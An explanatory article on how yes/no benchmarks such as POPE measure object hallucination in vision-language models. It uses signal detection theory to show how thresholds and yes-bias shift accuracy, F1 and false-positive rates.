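# How evaluation thresholds and yes-bias affect measured hallucination rates in vision-language models

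## How do yes/no questions measure hallucination?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A user can show it a photograph of a street and ask for a description, or ask whether there is a bicycle in the picture. These models sometimes say that an object is in an image when it is not, an error researchers call object hallucination. The error matters most when people or machines act on the answer. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that makes a wrong decision because it misreads its surroundings.

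Researchers usually test for hallucination by asking a model yes/no questions about images whose contents people have already labelled. They ask about both present and absent objects and count the mistakes. The hallucination rate on such a benchmark is the false-positive rate, which is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes". This rate depends both on how well the model tells present objects from absent ones and on how readily it says "yes". Most published scores don't separate these two factors, even though a developer can change how readily a model says "yes" without making it any better at recognising objects.

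### From image to answer

Li and colleagues describe a vision-language model as a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that aligns them. Much of the research in this field relies on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that uses a version of CLIP as its vision encoder and Vicuna-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, as its language model. A small two-layer network joins them. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, the joining network converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model continues the text.

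It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The logits depend on the image, the question and any text the model has already produced. For a yes/no question, the first token usually determines the answer, because it is "Yes" or "No". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) shows an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a cell phone in an image. The correct answer was "No", and the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, this roughly tenfold ratio means the logit for "No" was only about 2.3 higher than the logit for "Yes".

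A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so in this example it returns "No" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model would wrongly answer "Yes" to the same image in about one run in eleven. Yin and colleagues argue that greedy decoding is the right rule for a classification benchmark like this one, and in their experiments it scored well above sampling. Greedy decoding also makes results almost exactly repeatable. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, put the same 3,000 questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B twice and got the same decision on 2,998 of them. On the other two, the scores for "yes" and "no" were tied or nearly tied.

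### The POPE benchmark

Most of the debate about yes/no testing is based on one benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every question has the form "Is there a [object] in the image?" The standard version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset in which annotators marked 80 classes of everyday object. Each photograph has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In the sample file that Li and colleagues published with their code, the questions about the first image include one about a person (present) and one about a refrigerator (absent).

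The absent objects come from three sampling strategies, and each strategy produces its own set of 3,000 questions, called a split:

- The random split draws absent objects at random.
- The popular split takes the objects that are most frequent in the dataset as a whole and missing from the image at hand.
- The adversarial split takes the objects that most often appear together with the ones actually in the image. A snowboarding scene, for instance, may prompt a question about skis.

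The last two strategies are based on which objects models of the time tended to hallucinate. In captions that Li and colleagues examined from four models, on average between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. The models also tended to mention objects that often appear with dining tables when they described a dining table, whether or not those objects were in the image.

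Each of the three splits contains 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), the splits also share their images and their questions about present objects. A model's recall, the share of present objects that it affirms, should therefore hardly change between splits, while its false-positive rate can change a great deal. Later work often uses a larger version that adds two image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions.

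Before POPE, the common approach was to have the model describe an image and then check the description. The CHAIR metric, for example, is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. Li and colleagues found that this score depended on the wording of the prompt. When asked for a "short caption", LLaVA (the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5) scored 10.5%, better than its rival MultiModal-GPT. When asked for a "brief description", it wrote captions about 40% longer and scored 18.8%, worse than MultiModal-GPT. Scoring captions also requires hand-written rules to match the model's words to the annotators' labels. Yes/no questions avoid most of these problems.

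The same researchers checked whether a model's "yes" or "no" answers match what it reports unprompted. Two of their models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, gave a reasonable mix of answers. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "no" appeared in its own captions, and only 5 of 1,445 did for MiniGPT-4.

### Six measures from four counts

A yes/no question about an object has four possible outcomes, and a confusion matrix shows how often each occurred. The one below, from Jayakumar and Thilak's audit of how evaluation code extracts answers from model output, covers LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split with greedy decoding. They ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form, so the counts may differ slightly at full precision.

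| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,174 true positives | 326 false negatives (misses) | 1,500 |
| Object absent | 182 false positives (hallucinations) | 1,318 true negatives | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,356 | 1,644 | 3,000 |

All the usual measures follow from these four numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers among all questions | 2,492 ÷ 3,000 | 83.1% |
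| Precision | right answers among all "yes" answers | 1,174 ÷ 1,356 | 86.6% |
| Recall | "yes" answers among present objects | 1,174 ÷ 1,500 | 78.3% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2,348 ÷ 2,856 | 0.822 |
| Yes-rate | "yes" answers among all questions | 1,356 ÷ 3,000 | 45.2% |
| False-positive rate | "yes" answers among absent objects | 182 ÷ 1,500 | 12.1% |

Only the last row is a hallucination rate. Precision comes close, since 13.4% of this model's "yes" answers were wrong, but it also rises when a model correctly affirms more present objects while hallucinating just as often. F1 is a less direct measure. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the misses. It therefore excludes the 1,318 absent objects that the model correctly denied, and gives misses the same weight as hallucinations.

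F1 only loosely tracks the hallucination rate, as the other two splits show. The same model made 112 false positives on the popular split, a rate of 7.5%, and 43 on the random split, a rate of 2.9%. Recall stayed between 78.3% and 79.4% on all three splits. From the adversarial split to the random split, the hallucination rate fell by three quarters, while F1 rose only from 0.822 to 0.871.

### The model that always says "yes"

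A program that ignores the image and answers "yes" to every question has an accuracy of 50% on a balanced set. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.667. Its false-positive rate is 100%.

A program that always answers "yes" to balanced questions has an F1 of about 0.67, even though it ignores the image. A coin toss has the same accuracy but an F1 of 0.5, and a program that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero although it never hallucinates. In general, a program that says "yes" to a fixed share *y* of balanced questions, regardless of the image, has an F1 of *y* ÷ (*y* + 0.5), so its F1 rises as it says "yes" more often.

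Some early models answered "yes" to nearly every question. In the original POPE experiments, MultiModal-GPT did so for every question on the popular and adversarial splits, scoring 50.00% accuracy and an F1 of 66.67 out of 100. LLaVA said "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions, for an F1 of 66.98. These figures weaken the argument that POPE is more stable than caption scoring. To support it, Li and colleagues put the questions to LLaVA in four wordings, and F1 varied only between 66.67 and 68.65. But a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will score near 66.67 however the questions are worded. The test would have been more convincing on a model that gave both answers.

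### Recovering the hallucination rate

Many papers do not print the false-positive rate. On a balanced benchmark a reader can work it out from accuracy and yes-rate. Call these *A* and *Y*, call recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*, and write all of them as fractions. Half the questions concern present objects, where the model is right with frequency *R*. The other half concern absent objects, where it is right with frequency 1 − *F*. So:

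A = (R + 1 − F) ÷ 2

Y = (R + F) ÷ 2

Adding the two equations eliminates *F*, and subtracting the first from the second eliminates *R*:

**recall = Y + A − 0.5**

**false-positive rate = Y − A + 0.5**

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split, 0.452 − 0.831 + 0.5 gives 0.121, the 12.1% found by counting.

Readers can still calculate the hallucination rate on a balanced set when a paper reports only accuracy (*A*) and F1. F1 equals *R* ÷ (*Y* + 0.5), where *R* is recall and *Y* is the yes-rate, and solving for the yes-rate gives *Y* = (1 + F1 − 2*A*) ÷ (2 − 2·F1). This calculation magnifies rounding errors, increasingly so as F1 approaches 1. An accuracy of 0.831 and an F1 of 0.822 give a hallucination rate of 11.8%.

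The formulas also work on newer models. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of whether models rely on the image, reports POPE accuracy, F1 and yes-rate for nine newer models, but not their false-positive rates. The last two columns below are calculated from its adversarial results.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate | Recall (recovered) | False-positive rate (recovered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
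| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 84.8 | 38.5% | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.0% | 84.1 | 38.0% | 74% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 83.0% | 81.7 | 43.0% | 76% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.0% | 85.0 | 50.0% | 85% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 84.0% | 84.3 | 52.0% | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81.5% | 81.8 | 51.5% | 83% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 80.5% | 82.7 | 62.5% | 93% | 32% |
| Molmo2-4B | 77.5% | 80.8 | 67.5% | 95% | 40% |
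| Pixtral-12B | 72.5% | 77.0 | 69.5% | 92% | 47% |

The recovered recalls reproduce every printed F1 to within rounding, which confirms that the sample was balanced. Each split had only 100 absent objects, so a single answer moves the hallucination rate by one percentage point, and the gap between 15% and 18% means little. The gap between 2% and 15% is too large to be sampling noise, yet the two models with those rates, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-8B, have F1 scores of 84.8 and 85.0. *To See or To Please* describes POPE as saturated because seven of the nine models exceed 85% accuracy over all splits. That is a reasonable description of the accuracy scores, but the same nine models' adversarial hallucination rates range from 2% to 47%.

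A larger sample also shows that models with similar F1 scores can have very different false positive rates. Neuhaus and Hein report full confusion matrices for 17 models from around 2024, with 1,500 absent objects in each split. On the adversarial split, InternVL2.5-8B has an F1 of 85.6 and PaliGemma2-10B has an F1 of 85.5, but InternVL2.5-8B said yes to 346 absent objects (23.1%) and PaliGemma2-10B to 77 (5.1%).

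Both formulas depend on the even split between present and absent objects, and this can fail. Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's labels by hand and found that 9.3% of the questions marked "yes" were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, against 1.7% and 4.3% of those marked "no". Their corrected version leaves out the ambiguous cases, and present objects then make up only about 43% of the questions. For one model, Ovis2-4B, average accuracy on the corrected labels is 94.8% and the yes-rate 44.3%. The balanced formula would give a hallucination rate of −0.5%, which is impossible; the counts give 5.4%. If *p* is the share of present objects, the general version is:

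false-positive rate = ½ × (1 + (Y − A) ÷ (1 − p))

Label errors matter most where hallucinations are rare. Correcting the labels nearly doubled most models' false positives on the random split, largely because "yes" answers originally scored as correct referred to objects that were not in the image. A rate of 2% or 3% on this split with the original labels is therefore about as large as the label error.

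### What papers headline

Li and colleagues chose F1 as POPE's main metric and reported the yes-rate only as a reference. Their evaluation script prints accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and yes-rate, but not the false-positive rate. This convention has lasted. EvalScope, a current evaluation toolkit, lists the same five metrics in its *POPE* documentation and aggregates by F1. *ESC* (2026) and *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) use accuracy and F1, while *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which covers LLaVA-1.5 and newer models such as Qwen3-VL, reports mainly accuracy. *TGIF* (2026) includes the yes-rate, so the false-positive rate can be recovered. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, report only accuracy and F1 in their main POPE tables. They also use corrected labels for the MSCOCO part, so formulas that assume equal numbers of yes and no answers do not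 apply to their averages.

Accuracy and F1 are legitimate summaries of how well a model answers, but they are not hallucination rates. Some papers openly treat them as such. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states that higher POPE accuracy means fewer hallucinations, but the results of Neuhaus and Hein contradict this as a general rule. On the original random split, the most accurate of their 17 models, InternVL2.5-26B (94.7%), answered yes for 60 absent objects, while the least accurate, PaliGemma-3B (88.3%), did so for 11. PaliGemma-3B's accuracy was lower because it missed 340 objects that were present, compared with 98 for InternVL2.5-26B.

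## How can the hallucination rate change when the model sees no better?

A model computes one score for "Yes" and another for "No", but a yes/no benchmark records only the answer. If a developer raises every "No" score by the same amount, the model says "yes" less often. Its hallucination rate falls, but it also confirms fewer of the objects that are present. The model still gets the same information from the image. Signal detection theory, which comes from the experimental study of perception, separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes".

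### Margins and thresholds

The margin is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" at the answer position. *Seeing without Looking* defines it as log P(yes) − log P(no), which is equal because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, and that sum cancels in the subtraction. When LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 91.2% in the cell-phone example, the margin was about −2.3.

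Under greedy decoding, the model outputs "yes" when the margin is above zero, so the threshold is zero. A developer can choose another threshold. Raising it by 1 has the same effect on the model's answers as subtracting 1 from every margin.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes", covering about 3,453 present objects and roughly 260 absent ones. The median margin was 3.16, so raising the threshold from zero to 3.16 would turn about half of these answers into "no".

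### Two overlapping distributions

Margins are higher on average for present objects than for absent ones, but the two distributions overlap. For example, a fork half hidden under a napkin may have a lower margin than a refrigerator that would be plausible in the kitchen in the photograph but isn't there.

The threshold is a vertical line through both histograms. The share of the present-object histogram to its right is the recall, and the share of the absent-object histogram to its right is the false-positive rate. Together, these two rates make up the operating point. Since one line cuts both histograms, moving it to the right lowers both rates. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (Schmidt, 2013) describes the same trade-off in human observers, who make fewer false alarms under a stricter criterion but also fewer correct detections. A model can reduce its hallucinations without losing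 recall only if its sensitivity improves, so that the histograms overlap less.

A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two text-only language models on a test of whether a request needs an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

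### The ROC curve

Suppose that three present objects have margins of 4, 2 and −1, and three absent objects have margins of 1, −2 and −5. With a threshold above 4, the model answers "no" for all six objects, so recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. Lowering the threshold past 4 and 2 raises recall to two thirds. Lowering it past 1 adds a hallucination, for a false-positive rate of one third. Recall reaches 100% once the threshold drops below −1, and the false-positive rate reaches 100% once it drops below −5.

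Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at each step gives a staircase from the bottom left to the top right. This staircase is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it contains every operating point the model can reach as its threshold changes.

The area under the curve, or AUROC, measures sensitivity. Each absent object adds a column one third wide, whose height is the share of present objects with a higher margin. The heights here are 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 8/9. Counting pairs gives the same result, since the present object has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs. In general, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen present object has a higher margin than a randomly chosen absent one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a model that ignores the image and 1 for perfect separation.

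Adding the same number to every margin doesn't change their order, so it can't change the AUROC. But calculating the AUROC requires the margins themselves, which a reader can't reconstruct from accuracy and F1. Cacioli (2026) also points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with identical AUROC can operate at very different points on the ROC curve.

### Sensitivity and criterion from two rates

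If we also assume that the margins for present and absent objects follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, we can estimate both sensitivity and the position of the threshold from recall and the false-positive rate. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. If zero is midway between the means, the margins for absent objects centre on −d′/2 and those for present objects on +d′/2. The threshold's position on this scale is called the criterion, *c*.

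Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and let z be its inverse, which turns a share back into a position. Write *H* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate. Then:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Applying z to both sides gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

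**c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2**

A positive *c* means reluctance to say "yes". Under the same assumption, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark that applies these measures to vision-language models, converts d′ to balanced accuracy when *c* is zero: a d′ of 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

The formulas fail if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The same benchmark therefore calculates the rate for x "yes" answers out of n as (x + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1). For models that rarely hallucinate, this can make d′ depend heavily on the size of the test. With no false positives, z(F) is −2.58 for 100 absent objects and −3.40 for 1,500. The larger test adds 0.8 to d′, although the observed hallucination rate is zero in both cases.

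### A worked example

On POPE's adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 12.1% in the run by Jayakumar and Thilak. The z-values are 0.78 and −1.17. This gives:

d′ = 0.78 + 1.17 = 1.95

c = −(0.78 − 1.17) ÷ 2 = +0.19

On this split, then, the model was slightly biased toward answering "no". If the criterion moves to zero and d′ stays at 1.95, recall becomes Φ(0.975), or 83.5%, and the false-positive rate becomes Φ(−0.975), or 16.5%. These values come from the equal-spread formulas; nobody ran the model at this threshold.

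Accuracy rises from 83.1% to 83.5% and F1 from 0.822 to 0.835, but the hallucination rate rises by more than a third. In a set of 3,000 questions, the model would correctly say yes to about 79 more present objects and hallucinate about 65 more absent ones. If a paper reported only accuracy and F1, this could look like a small improvement, even though the model separates present from absent objects exactly as well as before.

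The criterion depends on the questions as well as the model. The same run gives a d′ of 2.26 and a *c* of +0.31 on the popular split, and 2.72 and +0.54 on the random split. The threshold was a margin of zero throughout, and recall hardly changed. The absent objects in the random split are easier to reject, so their margins are lower. This lowers the midpoint between the distributions for present and absent objects, leaving the fixed threshold further above it. Dong and colleagues make the same point about text-only benchmarks, where a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on the mix of examples. A *c* of +0.54 on one split and +0.19 on another therefore doesn't show that the model became more cautious.

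### Which threshold is best?

If a model switches its answer from "no" to "yes" for an object that is present with probability *s*, the effect on its hallucination rate depends on the measure.

The switch gains a right answer with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*, so it raises expected accuracy when *s* is above 0.5.

F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the number of "yes" answers plus the number of present objects. The switch adds 2*s* to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. A fraction rises if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction, so the switch raises F1 when 2*s* is greater than F1, or when *s* is greater than half of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Their result applies to calibrated probabilities,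 meaning that, for example, 30% of the objects given a probability of 30% are present. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5. Optimising for F1 therefore never requires more caution than optimising for accuracy, and usually requires less.

Saying "yes" can never lower the false-positive rate, so the best threshold for that rate alone is one so high that the model always says "no". A developer who wants few hallucinations and a useful model has to decide how bad a hallucination is compared with a miss. If a hallucination is three times as bad as a miss, the model should say "yes" only when *s* is above 0.75.

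The table applies these rules to the worked example, with d′ fixed at 1.95 and equal numbers of present and absent objects. Only the observed row is a measurement.

| Threshold | Criterion | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination costs three misses | +0.56 | 66.0% | 6.2% | 79.9% | 0.766 |
| Observed | +0.19 | 78.3% | 12.1% | 83.1% | 0.822 |
| Highest accuracy | 0 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0.835 |
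| Highest F1 | −0.17 | 87.3% | 21.0% | 83.2% | 0.839 |

The hallucination rate in the last row is more than three times the rate in the first, although the model's ability to recognise objects is the same in both. Accuracy barely changes near its maximum, so moving from the observed threshold to the one with the highest F1 changes accuracy by only about 0.1 points but raises the hallucination rate from 12.1% to 21.0%.

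Moving a threshold can raise F1 much more on less balanced data. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* describes a 2015 experiment on an artificial dataset, in which no classifier scored above 58.0% F1 at its default threshold. Tuning the threshold afterwards raised two of the classifiers to 67.5%, the highest score possible. A third, logistic regression, stayed at 56.5% or below because its scores put the examples in the wrong order, which no threshold can fix.

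### The share of present objects

Recall is calculated only on present objects and the false-positive rate only on absent ones, so changing the proportions of the two groups affects neither measure. Accuracy and F1 depend on both groups, so they can change. If only 10% of the questions in the worked example concerned present objects, the same model at the same threshold would still have a hallucination rate of 12.1%, but its accuracy would rise from 83.1% to 86.9% and its F1 would fall from 0.822 to 0.545.

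In Neuhaus and Hein's corrected version of POPE, about 43% of the questions are about objects that are present in the image. With that share, F1 would fall from 0.822 to 0.805 even if both rates stayed the same. Part of any difference in F1 between the original and corrected benchmarks is therefore due to the mix of questions.

The best thresholds also change when present objects are rare, because a "yes" then needs stronger evidence. When the share of present objects is 10%, the false-positive rate is 1.8% instead of 16.5% at the threshold with the highest accuracy, and 4.8% instead of 21.0% at the one with the highest F1.

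Lipton and colleagues point out that when the goal is to maximise F1, the best answer to one question depends on the other questions in the test. An object with a 10% probability of being present should get a "yes" if that is the highest probability in its batch. If the batch is large and all the other objects have a probability of 50%, the maximum F1 is close to two thirds and the cut-off is close to one third, so the same object should get a "no". With a fixed penalty for each type of error, the cut-off would be the same in both batches.

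They also prove that when a system has no information, always saying "yes" gives it an advantage in F1 however rare the positive cases are, not just on balanced questions like POPE's. They warn that this can matter in practice when labelling biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a system loses the features that predict a rare term, the F1-optimal threshold can make it assign that term frequently.

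### When the spreads differ

The d′ formula removes the effect of the threshold only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. Suppose the margins of absent objects have a spread of 1 and those of present objects a spread of σ, with averages a distance μ apart. Measured from the average of the absent objects, a threshold at *t* gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t) ÷ σ. Combining the two:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

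A plot of z(H) against z(F) is therefore a straight line with slope 1/σ. When the spreads are equal, the slope is 1, and the vertical distance between the line and the diagonal is d′ at every threshold. When the margins of present objects vary more than those of absent objects, the slope is below 1 and the distance grows as the threshold rises, so a model appears more sensitive merely because it says "yes" less often.

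Human observers often have slopes below 1. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* reports a median of 0.86 in a visual detection experiment. The error in ordinary d′ can be serious when sensitivity is low. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives the example of an observer whose sensitivity is 0.39 when the unequal spreads are taken into account, but whose ordinary d′ is zero if the criterion is sufficiently lenient.

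If LLaVA-1.5-7B has a slope of 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, then raising the threshold from the observed operating point until the false-positive rate is 5% increases the calculated d′ from 1.95 to 2.05. Lowering it until the rate is 20% reduces d′ to 1.88. What the model can recognise is the same in both cases. With this slope, setting *c* to zero gives an accuracy of 83.0%, which is no longer a gain, so the small accuracy gain in the worked example depends on the assumption of equal spreads. The large increase in hallucinations doesn't depend on that assumption, because the false-positive rate still rises, to 17.0%. F1 also still rises, to 0.830.

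If the slope *s* is known, a corrected measure, dₐ, avoids the problem:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Estimating the slope requires either the margins or answers at several thresholds, because a single confusion matrix gives only one point on the line. If the margins are available, AUROC is simpler because it doesn't assume a particular shape.

Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three text-only language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered factual questions. These slopes are based on the average log-probability of a written answer, so they don't give the slope for yes/no margins about images, but they do make it risky to assume equal spreads by default.

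### Does sensitivity stay constant in language models?

Signal detection theory treats sensitivity and criterion as separate, but a real change to a model or its prompt may affect both. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this on six open-weight language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether a human or an AI wrote each German text. The margin was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". To change the models' readiness to answer "AI", Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were by AI.

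Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average over 72 comparisons. It moved towards "AI" in 48 of them and didn't move in the other 24, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a proper test, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and d′ shifted reliably in three.

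Unequal spreads can't explain these changes in d′, because Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUROC, which a uniform shift of the margins can't alter. The prompt must therefore have changed how some texts ranked against others. The shift was nearly uniform across texts in the models before assistant training, but much less so afterwards. Swapping the order in which the prompt named "human" and "AI" had a similar effect to stating a share, changing the criterion by an average of 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

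The separation held approximately, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ after a prompt change is weak evidence of better recognition. The test is a limited guide to vision-language models because the task involved only text and many of the models judged authorship at close to chance, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises everyday objects fairly well.

Dong and colleagues moved the criterion another way, by adding a fixed direction to the internal activations of four language models and then training copies of the models to imitate the altered versions. The trained copies had a different criterion but no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion, so a model can become more or less willing to say "yes" even when its sensitivity has improved.

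Temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random, is a poor substitute for a threshold. On a yes/no question, it divides every margin by the same positive number. This doesn't change their signs or order, so greedy answers and AUROC stay the same. With longer answers, it can change what the model writes. In Cacioli's experiment, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion and raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15, but the models answered fewer questions correctly. On one set of questions, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B without assistant training fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, while its AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

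## Do vision-language models lean towards "yes", and how is the lean measured?

In the same POPE experiments, Li and colleagues found that a third early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered "yes" to almost everything, as LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT did. Its yes-rate was above 96% on every split. The other two of the five models they tested were closer to balance. MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 54.8% of the questions on the random split and 66.7% on the adversarial split. InstructBLIP's rates were 55.2% and 69.0%.

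Later papers cited these results as evidence that vision-language models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. The evidence since then is mixed. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to fewer than half of POPE's questions about MSCOCO photographs, but to nearly three quarters of those in a newer benchmark.

A model with a yes-rate near 100% may still be able to recognise objects. On the random split, LLaVA said "no" to only 139 of 3,000 questions, but 136 of those answers were correct. Its answers contained some information about the images, but its threshold for saying "yes" was so low that this information rarely affected the answer.

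### Does the training data explain it?

The usual explanation is that models learn to say "yes" during instruction tuning, when they are trained on example instructions and responses. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the tuning data of the same five models and found that none of it included hard negative instructions, which mention something the image doesn't show. A model trained only on instructions with true premises gets no practice at rejecting false ones. A survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), repeats this explanation and lists negative training data among the remedies.

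Liu and colleagues built LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 instructions. They gave GPT-4 a written list of the objects in each image, with positions and short captions, and asked it for both accurate and misleading instructions. Some of the misleading ones mention an absent object, such as a zebra where the image shows an elephant. Others give a real object the wrong attributes or change a fact such as a name or a date. Ten annotators checked 500 samples and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable.

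The researchers then tuned two models on this data and tested them on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions.

| Model | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 53% | 54% |
| MiniGPT-4, tuned | 58% | 68% |
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 62% | 55% |
| mPLUG-Owl, tuned | 69% | 78% |

Accuracy rose on both types of question, which a change of threshold alone can't cause. If every wrong answer was the opposite of the correct one, mPLUG-Owl's d′ rose from 0.43 to 1.27 and its criterion moved from −0.09 to +0.14. The tuning therefore improved sensitivity and raised the model's threshold for answering "yes".

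These results support negative training data as a remedy but are weaker evidence about the cause of the lean. The original MiniGPT-4 had almost no lean on this test and was close to chance on both types of question. All five models lacked hard negative instructions, yet their yes-rates on POPE's random split ranged from 55% to 100%, so some other factor must explain why MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP differ from the other three.

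Both teams also suspected long synthetic training texts, which can mention things that aren't in the image. InstructBLIP fits this explanation because it learned mostly from shorter, public datasets, but MiniGPT-4 doesn't, because it learned from long captions produced with ChatGPT. The lack of negative examples probably contributes to a yes-bias, but it doesn't predict which models will have one.

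### Four measures of the lean

The simplest measure is the yes-rate minus the true share of "yes" answers. Every "yes" answer is a true positive or a false positive, and every present object is a true positive or a miss. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the true positives:

**yes-rate − true share of "yes" = (false positives − misses) ÷ all questions**

The result is zero whenever a model makes as many errors of one kind as the other, so a perfect model and a coin toss on balanced questions both score zero.

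In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this measure, which they call the "yes percentage difference", on a scale from −1 to 1. Their benchmark has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions. They also use the false-positive ratio, which is the share of wrong answers that are "yes" and is different from the false-positive rate.

The third measure, Prediction Balance Offset (PBO), comes from the POPEv2 benchmark and is the yes-rate in percent minus 50. On balanced questions it equals the first measure. On unbalanced questions it can suggest a lean that doesn't exist. For example, a perfect model would have a PBO of about −7 on the corrected version of POPE, where 43% of the questions are about objects that are in the image.

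The criterion *c* from signal detection theory is a fourth measure. The table applies all four to balanced questions. The LLaVA-1.5-7B column uses the 182 false positives and 326 misses counted earlier on POPE's adversarial split.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Always "yes" | Coin toss | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate minus true share | −4.8 points | +50 points | 0 | 0 |
| False-positive ratio | 0.36 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |
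| PBO | −4.8 | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Criterion | +0.19 | not finite | 0 | not finite |

The yes percentage difference gets smaller as a model gets more accurate, even if the balance between its two kinds of error stays the same. If every answer is "yes" or "no", it follows from the other figures that Guan and colleagues report:

yes percentage difference = share of wrong answers × (2 × false-positive ratio − 1)

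In the human-judged results, LLaVA-1.5-13B got 52.9% of the questions wrong, and 76% of its wrong answers were "yes". The formula gives a difference of 0.275, and the paper reports 0.27. If the model had got only 10% of the questions wrong, with 76% of those errors still being "yes", the difference would have been 0.05.

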